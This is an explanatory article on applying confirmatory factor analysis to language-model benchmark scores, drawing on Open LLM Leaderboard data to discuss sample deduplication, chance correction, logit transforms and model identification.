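# Estimating a general-ability factor from language-model benchmark scores with confirmatory factor analysis

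## Benchmarks, correlated scores and the idea of a common factor

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with answers that a program can check. Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the subjects seem to have little in common. One explanation is that all the scores depend on a single ability that nobody observes directly. Confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical method from the study of human tests, lets researchers check whether the correlations between scores follow the pattern that a single ability would produce. If they do, the method also estimates how strongly each benchmark reflects the supposed ability and where each language model stands on it.

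### Six benchmarks on one leaderboard

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that a language model answers correctly. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticizes AI researchers for often reporting these scores as if they were capabilities, for example by treating a good result on mathematics problems as an ability to do mathematics. But a score can also rise because the training text contained the questions (contamination), or fall because the answer key contains errors.

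A leaderboard is a public table of many language models' scores on the same benchmarks, usually ranked by average score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, staff found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores, so they began to run every model on the same questions in the same order. In June 2024 they replaced all the benchmarks because the old ones had become too easy, contained errors or had leaked into training data. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, but researchers still use the data. Federiakin (2025) analysed the scores of 1,543 models on the six new benchmarks in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*.

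The six differ a good deal in what a language model has to do.

- IFEval tests obedience to explicit instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) consists of 23 tasks, from evaluating logical expressions to understanding dates. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes the selection: out of more than 200 tasks in an older collection, BBH kept suitable ones on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater.
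- MATH level 5 requires the exact final answer to a hard competition problem. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and graded them from 1 to 5, and the leaderboard kept only the top grade.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to resist a web search. Skilled non-experts with web access got 34% right and experts 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).
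- MuSR requires several steps of reasoning about a long story. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, used a language model to generate its 756 problems, in which the reader must find a murderer, say where a character would look for an object, or assign people to jobs.
- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in fields such as law, physics and psychology, many at college level. Its predecessor MMLU offered four answers to each question, and *MMLU-Pro* (2024) raised the number to ten.

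These descriptions state the skill each benchmark is meant to test, but a language model can sometimes answer correctly without using it. In one BBH task, the input is a list of drawing commands and the answer is the shape they draw. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that the answer is "triangle" whenever the list has three line commands, so a model can find it by counting them.

### Variance, correlation and the positive manifold

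Suppose that five language models take three benchmarks, with these (invented) results in percent:

| Language model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 13 | 50 |
| B | 36 | 9 | 46 |
| C | 42 | 25 | 72 |
| D | 56 | 41 | 58 |
| E | 78 | 37 | 74 |
| Mean | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Variance | 306 | 200 | 160 |

The variance measures how widely the scores on a benchmark spread. For Knowledge, the distances from the mean are −12, −14, −8, 6 and 28. Their squares add up to 1,224, and dividing by four (one less than the number of language models) gives a variance of 306. Its square root, about 17.5, is the standard deviation, which is in percentage points like the scores.

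Correlation measures whether language models that score above the mean on one benchmark also tend to score above the mean on another. To calculate the covariance of Knowledge and Instructions, we multiply each model's distance from the mean on Knowledge by its distance from the mean on Instructions, add the five products and again divide by four, which gives 150. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (17.5 and 12.6) gives a correlation of 0.68. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Knowledge and Mathematics correlate at 0.81, and Mathematics and Instructions at 0.67.

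All three correlations are positive. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Rankings can still differ between tests. For example, D is the best at Mathematics but only third at Instructions.

Real benchmark scores also correlate positively. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found only positive correlations, from 0.35 to 0.99, among 12 tests across 591 language models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations for all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, though the analysis allowed pairs with as few as five language models in common, which is very few for a correlation. The correlations vary in strength. Hugging Face found that MMLU-Pro and BBH scores were rather closely related on its new leaderboard, but warned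 that scores on the leaderboard's six benchmarks are not always correlated.

Factor analysis requires scores that vary between models. When every language model in the sample scores near 100% on a benchmark, little variation remains to correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Krakauer therefore treats such a saturated benchmark as useless for factor analysis, however good its questions are.

### One hidden variable, and other ways to get the same pattern

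The scores in the table were generated from a hidden value for each language model, which is −2 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C, 1 for D and 2 for E. A model's Knowledge score is 50 plus 10 times its hidden value, its Mathematics score is 25 plus 8 times that value, and its Instructions score is 60 plus 6 times that value. Each score also includes a separate remainder. For example, D's remainder in Mathematics adds 8 points. The remainders for each benchmark are uncorrelated with the hidden value and with the remainders for the other benchmarks.

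The three benchmarks share only the hidden value, which produces all three correlations between them. It correlates at 0.90 with Knowledge, 0.89 with Mathematics and 0.75 with Instructions. The product of its correlations with Knowledge and Instructions is 0.68, which is the correlation between those two benchmarks, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Statisticians call such an unobserved variable a latent variable, or a factor. A benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor, which in this simple case is its correlation with the factor.

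Correlations alone don't show an analyst what produced them, because mechanisms other than a common factor can also create a positive manifold, in which all the scores correlate positively. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark score is the sum of 60 of them picked at random. Two benchmarks will then share about 36 skills, and if the skills vary equally, their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though there is no general ability in this example. Krakauer lists Thomson's theory with two later ones, in which abilities strengthen each other as they develop, or different tests use overlapping mental processes.

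Language models' scores may also correlate for other reasons. Developers train the models on much the same internet text. They also design each new model to beat the last, so a sample spanning several years contains early models that score low across benchmarks and later ones that score high. This alone raises the correlations. Kearns mainly suspects size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. Larger models score better on most tasks, so a factor that looks like an ability may be little more than a proxy for the parameter count, which is already public for many models.

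### Three methods that look alike

Three statistical methods reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers. Their outputs can look nearly the same, so readers can easily draw conclusions that the method used does not support.

Principal component analysis puts the benchmarks on a common scale and then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the language models. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks. Krakauer defines a general factor as the first component. Principal components are often enough for description and prediction. For example, Kearns recounts how Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the first three components of a set of scores to forecast results on other tasks.

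The method does not test a hypothesis that could turn out false. Any table of scores has a first component, and if all the correlations are positive, matrix algebra guarantees that all its weights are positive too, even in Thomson's world. The method also does not separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. In the invented table, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance (after rescaling), while the hidden value accounts for only 73%, because the component has absorbed some of the variance specific to individual benchmarks.

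Factor analysis makes that separation by dividing each benchmark's variance into a part that comes from the factors and a residual part, which may be noise or a skill that only this benchmark needs. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it by treating tasks as the test items and language models as the respondents, and calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". That seems suitably cautious, since the calculation doesn't depend on what kind of thing took the test.

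In exploratory factor analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the analyst uses the data to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only factors that are stronger than those in random data of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this rule to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and the result indicated a single factor. Exploratory analysis is a good way to find a structure worth testing but a poor way to test it, because the analyst has chosen the structure to suit the data. When there are two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the analyst picks among them by a convention called rotation. The names researchers give the factors depend partly on that choice.

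In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states before looking at the fit how many factors there are, which benchmarks load on which factors, and which residuals, if any, may correlate. The computer estimates the free parameters, and the analyst compares the correlations this structure implies with the observed ones. With a single factor behind all the benchmarks, the equation is the same as in a one-factor exploratory analysis, but the analyst has committed in advance to that factor alone explaining every correlation in the table. Any correlation left between two benchmarks after accounting for the factor counts against the hypothesis.

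Ilić and Gignac first hypothesized a general ability above four narrower abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. This model failed because it gave negative estimates for some variances, and a variance cannot be negative. They then used exploratory analysis to find a different structure, which fitted acceptably. Because they used the same data to help find it, its fit is weaker evidence than a successful first prediction would have been.

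If a factor model passes its fit tests, the correlations are compatible with its structure. This does not show that the factor exists as a cause inside the language models, because overlapping skills of the kind Thomson proposed can produce the same correlations, and so may a structure nobody thought to try. Comparing rival models helps with the problem of untried structures. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six structures, including a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark, a single general factor, and a general factor together with benchmark-specific factors.

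### From schoolroom tests to leaderboards

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on diverse mental tests correlated positively, and proposed a single common factor, a latent variable he called *g*, to account for these correlations. Psychologists have argued ever since about what *g* is.

For a long time there were too few language models to run a factor analysis on their scores. By 2023 there were enough, and Burnell, Hao and colleagues published an exploratory analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The same year, David Ilić looked for a general factor in leaderboard scores. He and Gilles Gignac then developed this work into a confirmatory analysis, using data from March 2024. In 2025 Federiakin published confirmatory analyses of both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2026 Hardy and colleagues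 analysed answers to individual questions, rather than benchmark totals, for more than 4,000 leaderboard entries.

### Why anyone wants the number

The most practical use of the factor is ranking models. Federiakin objects to ranking them by a plain average, which treats the benchmarks as interchangeable, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how much they reveal about the ability in question. A factor score, the estimate of one language model's position on the factor, gives more weight to the benchmarks that reflect the factor most clearly. It can still rank models wrongly. In the invented table, B has a higher hidden value than A but scores lower on all three benchmarks, so no sensible weighting of those scores would rank B above A.

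Researchers who study scaling, the way performance grows with model size or computing power, have a different reason to estimate common factors. Burnell and colleagues note that size correlates closely with performance on some tasks but not at all on others, and suggest that the two groups of tasks may draw on different abilities. If so, it makes more sense to relate size to the abilities than to each task. Hardy and colleagues also found that the effect of size is more stable on the general factor than on raw scores. On a scale where 1 means that the effect does not vary at all with circumstances such as who submitted the model, its stability was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw scores. However, if Kearns is right that such a factor is largely a proxy for size, this stable relation is less informative than it appears.

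The number could also help distinguish general gains from specific ones. Language model D beats E at Mathematics, 41 to 37, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would prefer D. But in the recipe, E has the higher hidden value, and D leads only because the remainders add 8 points to its score and subtract 4 from E's. Developers of real language models have no such recipe, so when a new training method raises a mathematics score, they need an estimate of the common part to tell whether the model has improved in general or only at mathematics.

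## Choosing the language models and benchmarks and preparing the scores

A confirmatory factor analysis starts from a table with one row per language model and one column per benchmark. The main analyses so far took their tables from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had two versions. Version 1 used six older benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Its results table, in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, has about 7,260 rows. Version 2 used six newer benchmarks, and according to Hugging Face, its table has about 4,580 rows. Before fitting the factor model, the analyst has to decide which rows and columns to keep and how to scale the scores.

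### Thousands of entries, far fewer independent ones

Many entries on the leaderboard are variants of a few base models. Some are fine-tunes, which are models trained further on extra data. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several language models, or quantized copies, which store the same parameters at lower precision. Hugging Face found entries near the top of version 1 that had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The version 2 table has a column for numerical precision, so one language model can fill several rows.

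The standard formulas of factor analysis assume independent cases. Hardy and colleagues call the violation of this assumption pseudo-replication, and expect that it makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the estimated structure towards the largest families. Suppose 500 fine-tunes of one base model differ widely in how well they follow instructions (IFEval) but hardly at all in what they know (MMLU-Pro). Adding them to the sample weakens the correlation between the two benchmarks, although the benchmarks themselves have not changed.

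Ilić and Gignac made the most careful published attempt to remove duplicates. They downloaded 3,862 version 1 entries in March 2024 and thinned them in several steps:

- A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, which groups entries that lie close together, removed near-copies and left 2,680. They tuned its distance setting by watching how it treated groups of known variants.
- Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the site. One more differed from another entry only in a capital letter, so 2,415 remained.
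- For a stricter sample, they read the names and parameter counts and dropped 816 entries that looked too similar to others, which left 1,599.
- For the strictest sample, they went back to the 2,415 and treated two entries as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and at most 20 single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This left 591.

The results were highly similar in all three samples, so they reported those from the smallest. This similarity is reassuring about the loadings, but less so than if the samples were independent, because both smaller samples were drawn from the 2,415. The name rule is also crude. Twenty edits can turn any name of up to 20 characters into any other of that length, so the rule treats two unrelated language models with short names and equal parameter counts as duplicates. It also counts a fine-tune as a new language model if its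 name is long and unlike the original's.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when cases come in groups. If N entries fall into families of size m, and a share ρ of the variance in scores lies between families (the intraclass correlation), then the effective number of independent entries is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 4,000 entries in 200 families of 20, with ρ = 0.5, the denominator, called the design effect, is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the entries carry as much information as about 380 independent ones. Adding more fine-tunes from the same 200 families would hardly help, since ten times as many entries would raise the effective number only to about 398.

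This calculation is for an average score. Factor analysis uses covariances, for which the loss is usually smaller. If the scores are normally distributed and half of each covariance also lies between families, the formula uses 0.5 squared, which gives a design effect of 5.75 and leaves about 700 effective entries. Software that assumes independence would then report standard errors about 2.4 times too small.

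The simplest remedy is to keep one entry per family. This makes the cases roughly independent, but in the example it discards 3,800 entries, including information about how fine-tunes differ. The analyst also needs to know which family each entry belongs to. The version 2 table lists each entry's base model, but a merge has several parents and belongs to no single family. The analyst then has to choose which entry to keep, and it is safer to draw one at random from each family, fit the factor model, and repeat this many times to see how much the loadings change.

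An analyst can keep every entry by using cluster-robust standard errors. The software estimates the loadings as usual, then calculates their uncertainty by adding up the contributions within each family and treating only the family totals as independent. This method needs a good number of families, and large families still influence the loadings more than small ones. Federiakin used related robust standard errors that correct for scores that are not normally distributed, but he analysed his 1,543 entries as independent cases.

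A random-effects model also estimates how much families differ. It requires much more computation and more assumptions, for example that the group effects follow a normal distribution. Hardy and colleagues used such a model when they related ability to model size, but they grouped the entries by contributor instead of base model, so related models submitted by different people still counted as unrelated.

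Even after duplicates are removed, the choice of language models affects every loading because it determines the spread of ability in the sample. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 in a broad sample, so the factor accounts for 0.64 of its variance and the remaining 0.36 is residual. In a sample with half the spread of ability, the factor's contribution falls to a quarter of its former value, or 0.16, while the residual stays at 0.36. The loading is then the square root of 0.16/0.52, or 0.55. A study limited to small language models will therefore tend to find a weaker factor than one that mixes small and large models, even if the benchmarks work equally well in both.

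### How many benchmarks, and how different

Three benchmarks are enough to estimate a single factor but not to test whether one factor explains their correlations. The analyst needs all three correlations to calculate the three loadings, so no degrees of freedom remain for a test. Four benchmarks give six correlations for four loadings, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The six benchmarks on version 2 give 15 correlations for six loadings, which leaves nine.

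Adding benchmarks helps only if they differ from one another. Suppose that four benchmarks each have a true loading of 0.6 on general ability, so that each pair correlates at 0.36, except that the last two consist of nearly the same questions and correlate at 0.95. Fitting one factor by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives loadings of about 0.97 for the last two and 0.37 for the first two. The factor now represents what the last two share, and the first two look like poor measures of general ability even though their true loadings are just as high.

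Real data contain such highly correlated benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's sample of 591 language models, three knowledge tests built from different MMLU subjects correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, and tests of European and US history correlated at 0.97. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, in which a language model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words. Ilić and Gignac had to let several pairs of residuals correlate to get an acceptable fit. An analyst can often avoid adding these correlations by dropping one benchmark from a highly correlated pair or averaging the two into a single column before the analysis.

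Splitting benchmarks into their component tasks also adds columns to the score table. Federiakin recommends it because more observed variables reduce the uncertainty in each language model's estimated ability. He also points out that tasks common to both leaderboard versions could be used to put the two versions on a shared scale. But tasks from one benchmark often share a question format and a scoring program, so splitting is likely to produce new columns that nearly duplicate each other.

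### Benchmarks that are too hard or too easy

A benchmark contributes to the factor only where the language models' scores on it differ. The table uses data from Hardy and colleagues to compare the average share of questions answered correctly on version 2 with the share expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | Average score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 0.124 | 0 |
| GPQA | 0.301 | 0.25 |
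| MMLU-Pro | 0.340 | about 0.10 |
| IFEval | 0.418 | about 0 |
| MuSR | 0.428 | about 0.34 |
| BBH | 0.491 | differs by task |

MATH level 5 has a floor at zero. Language models that can't solve any of the problems all score about the same, even if they differ in other ways, so the benchmark only distinguishes between models in the upper part of the sample. On GPQA and MuSR, the floor is the score expected from guessing. The average of 0.301 on GPQA is higher than the 0.124 on MATH level 5, but only five points above chance. When Hugging Face launched version 2, it observed that most language models scored close to chance on GPQA and that few beat chance on MuSR. Differences between scores near chance are mostly luck, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks, so the benchmark's loading falls.

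The scoring program caused some of the low MATH scores. It accepted an answer only if a fixed phrase introduced it, and it misread many sets, intervals and matrices. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that staff used a better program to rescore all 3,751 language models submitted by then. The average rose by 4.66 percentage points. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and those for the DeepSeek family almost tripled. The DeepSeek models had usually put their answers in a box, which the old program could not read. Federiakin downloaded his data in November 2024, before the correction. His MATH scores therefore partly reflect which families used the expected format, which may be one reason MATH has a low loading in his results.

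The same problem occurs when scores are near the ceiling. Version 1 had both a floor and a ceiling. In the data of Ilić and Gignac, half of the language models scored above 82% on HellaSwag, while half scored below 9% on GSM8K. Among newer language models, even many below the top of the rankings score near the ceiling in mathematics. On LLM Stats' *MATH-500* leaderboard, which uses 500 problems selected from MATH, 32 language models average 93.2% and the best has 99.2%. With so little room left, a few faulty questions or a slightly different prompt can produce differences as large as those between the language models.

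Floors can also make correlations look stronger than they are within any part of the range. On the US history test, the scores of the 591 language models have a kurtosis of −1.64, which is lower than for a flat distribution and typical of two clumps. These are probably the language models that guess and those that can do the test. When two tests both split the sample this way, their correlation depends mainly on whether the same language models are in the upper clump on both, and very little on differences within that clump. Detecting this requires a scatter plot of each pair of benchmarks as well as the correlation matrix.

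### Averages as parcels

Version 2 has more than 20,000 questions. A factor model of individual questions needs at least one parameter per question, and usually two, so it would have far more parameters than there are language models. Federiakin therefore analysed the benchmark averages. Psychologists call an average of several test items a parcel. Hardy and colleagues kept the individual questions, but had to repeatedly draw small sets of them from each benchmark, fit the factor models to every draw and combine the results.

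Parcels reduce the data to a manageable six columns, but they hide differences between the tasks within each benchmark. They also tend to give higher loadings to benchmarks with more tasks. Suppose that every task has a loading of 0.6 on general ability and that the rest of its variance is specific to the task. If a benchmark averages 23 such tasks, as BBH does, the specific parts largely cancel out and the average has a loading of 0.96. If it averages three tasks, as MuSR does, the loading is 0.79. Federiakin found a loading of 0.97 or more for BBH and took it as a sign that BBH comes especially close to the general factor. But the high loading may instead reflect the number of tasks, since averaging 23 tasks with loadings of only 0.6 would produce almost the same figure.

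### Correcting for guessing

Version 1 reported raw percentages for every benchmark, as a member of the leaderboard's staff confirmed to a user, Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* For version 2, the staff rescaled scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

chance-corrected score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance),

with all scores in percent. A raw score below chance becomes 0. The forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* contains a real case. Its writer ran the language model Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro and got 18.61% right. With ten options, guessing gives 10%, so the corrected score is 100 × 8.61/90 = 9.57, which is exactly what the leaderboard had published.

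When the parts of a benchmark have different numbers of answer options, each part needs its own correction for guessing. The staff explained the steps to another user, Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*, using MuSR as the example. Murder mysteries have two options, object placements five and team allocations three, so guessing gives 50%, 20% and 33.3%. A language model with raw scores of 55%, 30% and 40% has corrected scores of 10, 12.5 and 10, and their average, 10.8, is its MuSR score.

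Correcting for guessing can reverse a ranking. Hugging Face gives the example of two language models, A and B, on two hard benchmarks, one with free answers and one with two options per question. A scores 0 on the first and 52 on the second, while B scores 10 and 40, so A leads on the raw average by 26 to 25. But 52 and 40 are both about what random guessing would score. After correction, A has 0 and 4 and B has 10 and 0, so B leads with an average of 5 to A's 2.

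The correction is only approximate. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options, and the staff agreed that the assumption of ten did not fit every case. Object placement questions in MuSR have between two and five options, but the staff told recojt in *Normalization for MuSR object placement* that the leaderboard treats them all as having five. In both cases the leaderboard subtracts too little. Setting below-chance scores to 0 also biases scores upward, because bad luck no longer cancels good luck. A language model that guesses on 250 two-option questions will average about 2.5 after correction instead of 0.

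### Logits and the problem of zero

Ordinary factor analysis treats a score as a straight-line function of ability plus a normally distributed remainder. Percentages don't fit this description. A straight line eventually predicts scores above 100 or below 0, and the scores bunch together near both limits. Federiakin therefore converted the version 2 scores to logits. For a score p between 0 and 1,

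logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of 2.20 and 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. In logits, the step from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the number of errors, is almost four times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.55. Logits also have no upper or lower limit. Federiakin shows that a linear factor model of logits approximates an established model for bounded test scores, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima proposed in the 1970s. He seems to have left the version 1 scores untransformed, since the intercepts he reports for them are average percentages, so his estimates for the two versions are not directly comparable.

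The logit of 0 is minus infinity, so the analyst has to replace scores of exactly 0, which occur on MATH and wherever the chance correction has set a low result to 0. One common solution adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one, which gives a logit of −7.9 for a score of zero on the 1,324 problems of MATH level 5. Replacing zero with 0.0001 gives −9.2, and replacing it with 0.000001 gives −13.8. If a few hundred language models have a zero, this arbitrary number can dominate the variance of the column. Federiakin's method requires scores strictly between 0 and 1, but his main text gives no rule for zeros. An analyst should state the rule used and repeat the analysis with another one.

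Missing scores are a smaller problem on this leaderboard. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, between 4,237 and 4,240 of 4,287 language models have results on each benchmark, and dropping the models with missing scores changes little. In a table with many gaps, dropping every incomplete row could leave almost no models. Full-information maximum likelihood instead uses whatever scores each model has. It gives sound estimates if the gaps depend only on scores in the table, but not if developers leave out bad results.

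### The same language models, raw and corrected

Federiakin analysed 1,543 language models twice, once with raw scores and once with chance-corrected scores for BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, taking logits both times. With the correction, GPQA's loading fell from 0.845 to 0.652 and MuSR's from 0.604 to 0.547. MATH's loading rose from 0.513 to 0.567, although its scores had not changed. The other three loadings moved by about 0.01 or less. The correction therefore makes GPQA look like a middling measure of general ability rather than one of the better ones.

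The chance correction alone cannot have changed GPQA's loading, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another leaves every correlation the same. The change must come from the cut-off at zero and the logit, which stretches differences between scores near zero. Guessing on 448 four-option questions gives an average of 112 correct answers, give or take about nine. After correction, going from 113 to 117 correct answers adds 1.6 to the logit, while going from 130 to 157 adds only 1.0. Correcting for chance and then taking the logit therefore magnifies differences that are mostly luck. The standard deviation of GPQA's logits, calculated from the intercepts Federiakin reports, was 0.17 with raw scores and 2.5 with corrected ones.

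Federiakin instead concludes that the correction suppressed random noise, because the reliability of the ability estimates (the share of variance in the combined scores that comes from the factor) rose from 0.579 to 0.789. But his formula adds up the six logits without first giving them equal spread, and in the raw analysis MATH accounts for about four fifths of the variance that does not come from the factor. The correction increases the spread of the other benchmarks' scores, so MATH counts for less in the sum. If all the benchmarks are given the same spread, his own estimates imply a reliability of about 0.89 for the raw scores and 0.86 for the corrected ones.

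Correcting scores for chance is useful in a plain average, because benchmarks with different numbers of answer options have different chance scores. In a factor analysis with logits, the correction is risky when many language models score near chance. Also running the factor analysis on corrected percentages, without the logit, would show whether a loading depends on the transformation.

### Score tables after the leaderboard

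In March 2025, burtenshaw, who works at Hugging Face, announced that the leaderboard had been retired. Its data therefore include no language models released after early 2025. They cover only models with downloadable parameters, which excludes the closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Larger collections now exist, but most language models have results on only a few benchmarks. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) present Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results, which held 22,235 language models and 2,273 benchmarks in June 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that covers 5,816 language models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. A table of every one of those models against every benchmark would have 3.7 million cells, so at most about 3% have an entry.

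An analyst could look for a denser block within such a collection, perhaps ten benchmarks that a few hundred language models have all taken. The scores would still come from different prompts and scoring programs, whereas the leaderboard ran every model the same way. Many would also come from the models' developers, as do all 32 results on the MATH-500 page of LLM Stats. Because developers choose which benchmarks to report, a missing score is more likely to be a low one, and full-information maximum likelihood cannot correct for this.

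## Specifying, identifying and estimating the one-factor model

Once the score table is ready, the analyst writes a one-factor model of how a single ability would produce the scores. The model has one equation for each benchmark, and the same ability appears in every equation.

### An equation for each benchmark

For one language model's score on one benchmark, the equation is

y = μ + λθ + ε.

- y is the score, in percent, logits or whatever unit the analyst has chosen.
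- θ (theta) is the language model's ability, meaning its position on the general-ability factor. The average ability in the sample is 0 by convention.
- μ (mu), the intercept, is the score that the equation predicts for a language model of average ability.
- λ (lambda), the loading, is the number of units by which the predicted score rises when θ rises by 1.
- ε (epsilon), the residual, is the difference between the actual and the predicted score. It averages 0 on each benchmark, and its variance is the residual variance, ψ (psi).

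Each benchmark has its own μ, λ and ψ, and each language model has its own θ. Federiakin uses nearly the same notation, while Kearns writes x = Lf + e, without an intercept. Leaving out the intercept makes no difference if the scores are first centred on their averages.

Federiakin's estimates for the chance-corrected scores on version 2 illustrate the equation. BBH has an intercept of −1.318 logits and a loading of 0.980, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1. A language model of average ability therefore has a predicted score of −1.318 logits, or about 21%. The predicted score is 42% for a language model one standard deviation above average and 9% for one a standard deviation below. The residual has a standard deviation of 0.25 logits, so about two thirds of language models with average ability should score between 17% and 26%.

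For MATH, the intercept is −4.032 logits and the loading is 1.706. The predicted score is 1.7% for a model of average ability and 8.9% for a model one standard deviation above average. But the residual's standard deviation is 2.48 logits, so about two thirds of models with average ability should score between 0.15% and 17%. Ability therefore predicts MATH scores poorly, even though MATH has the largest loading of the six benchmarks in logits. This is why analysts usually compare standardized loadings, which account for how widely each benchmark's scores vary.

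The equation comes with two assumptions: the residuals do not correlate with ability, and the residuals for different benchmarks do not correlate with each other. The second is the central claim of the one-factor hypothesis. Among language models of equal ability, a good result on one benchmark should not help predict the result on another. Psychometricians call this local independence.

### The correlations that one factor implies

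Nobody observes θ, so the analyst cannot check the equations directly. But they imply a particular pattern of covariances between the scores, which the analyst can compare with the data. For benchmarks 1 and 2, the intercepts are constants and drop out, which leaves the covariance of λ₁θ + ε₁ with λ₂θ + ε₂. Multiplying out gives four terms:

λ₁λ₂ var(θ) + λ₁ cov(θ, ε₂) + λ₂ cov(ε₁, θ) + cov(ε₁, ε₂).

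The two assumptions make the last three terms zero. If φ (phi) is the variance of ability, then

covariance of benchmarks 1 and 2 = λ₁λ₂φ,

variance of benchmark 1 = λ₁²φ + ψ₁.

In matrix form, the same result for all the benchmarks is Σ = φλλᵀ + Ψ, where Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix implied by the model, λ is the column of loadings, and Ψ is a matrix with the residual variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The observed covariance matrix is usually called S.

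The formulas are simpler when ability and all the scores have a variance of 1. Covariances are then correlations, and the model-implied correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂. The variance formula becomes 1 = λ₁² + ψ₁, so a benchmark's residual variance is one minus its squared loading.

This product rule is restrictive. With four benchmarks, r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ all have to be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. Spearman and his followers used this condition to test for a single factor by hand. It also works on the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published for their 591 language models. Take the commonsense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the word problems of GSM8K, and a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions from MMLU:

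| Pairs of tests | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag with GSM8K; WinoGrande with the composite | 0.58 and 0.73 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag with the composite; WinoGrande with GSM8K | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag with WinoGrande; GSM8K with the composite | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.76 |

The first two products agree almost exactly, but the third is nearly twice as large, so a single factor cannot produce all six correlations. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, or the two mathematics tests, must share something besides that factor.

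### Fixing the scale and the sign

Before estimating the model, the analyst has to make sure that it is identified, meaning that the data and the constraints determine a unique value for each parameter. The teaching notes *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* give the equation 5 = a + b as an example of non-identification, because a and b could be 2 and 3, or 10 and −5.

A factor model without further constraints has the same problem, because ability has no natural unit. For the first section's invented table of three benchmarks, the recipe used loadings of 10 for Knowledge, 8 for Mathematics and 6 for Instructions, and the hidden values had a variance of 2.5. The implied covariance of Knowledge and Mathematics is 10 × 8 × 2.5 = 200, as in the table. But doubling every hidden value and halving every loading would give the same covariances, and so would any other change of unit.

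The analyst therefore has to choose a unit, and there are two common ways to do so:

| What the analyst fixes | Knowledge loading | Mathematics loading | Instructions loading | Variance of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variance of ability, at 1 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 1 |
| The Knowledge loading, at 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 250 |

In the first row, a loading is the number of percentage points gained per standard deviation of ability. In the second row, ability is measured in points on the Knowledge benchmark. The University of Washington SMART Center's short guide, *CFA Cheat Sheet* (2026), notes that the two methods fit equally well, but an analyst needs to know which one the software used. Fixing the variance is more convenient for benchmarks, since there is rarely a reason to choose one of them to set the scale. It also gives every loading a standard error, whereas a loading fixed at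 1 has none.

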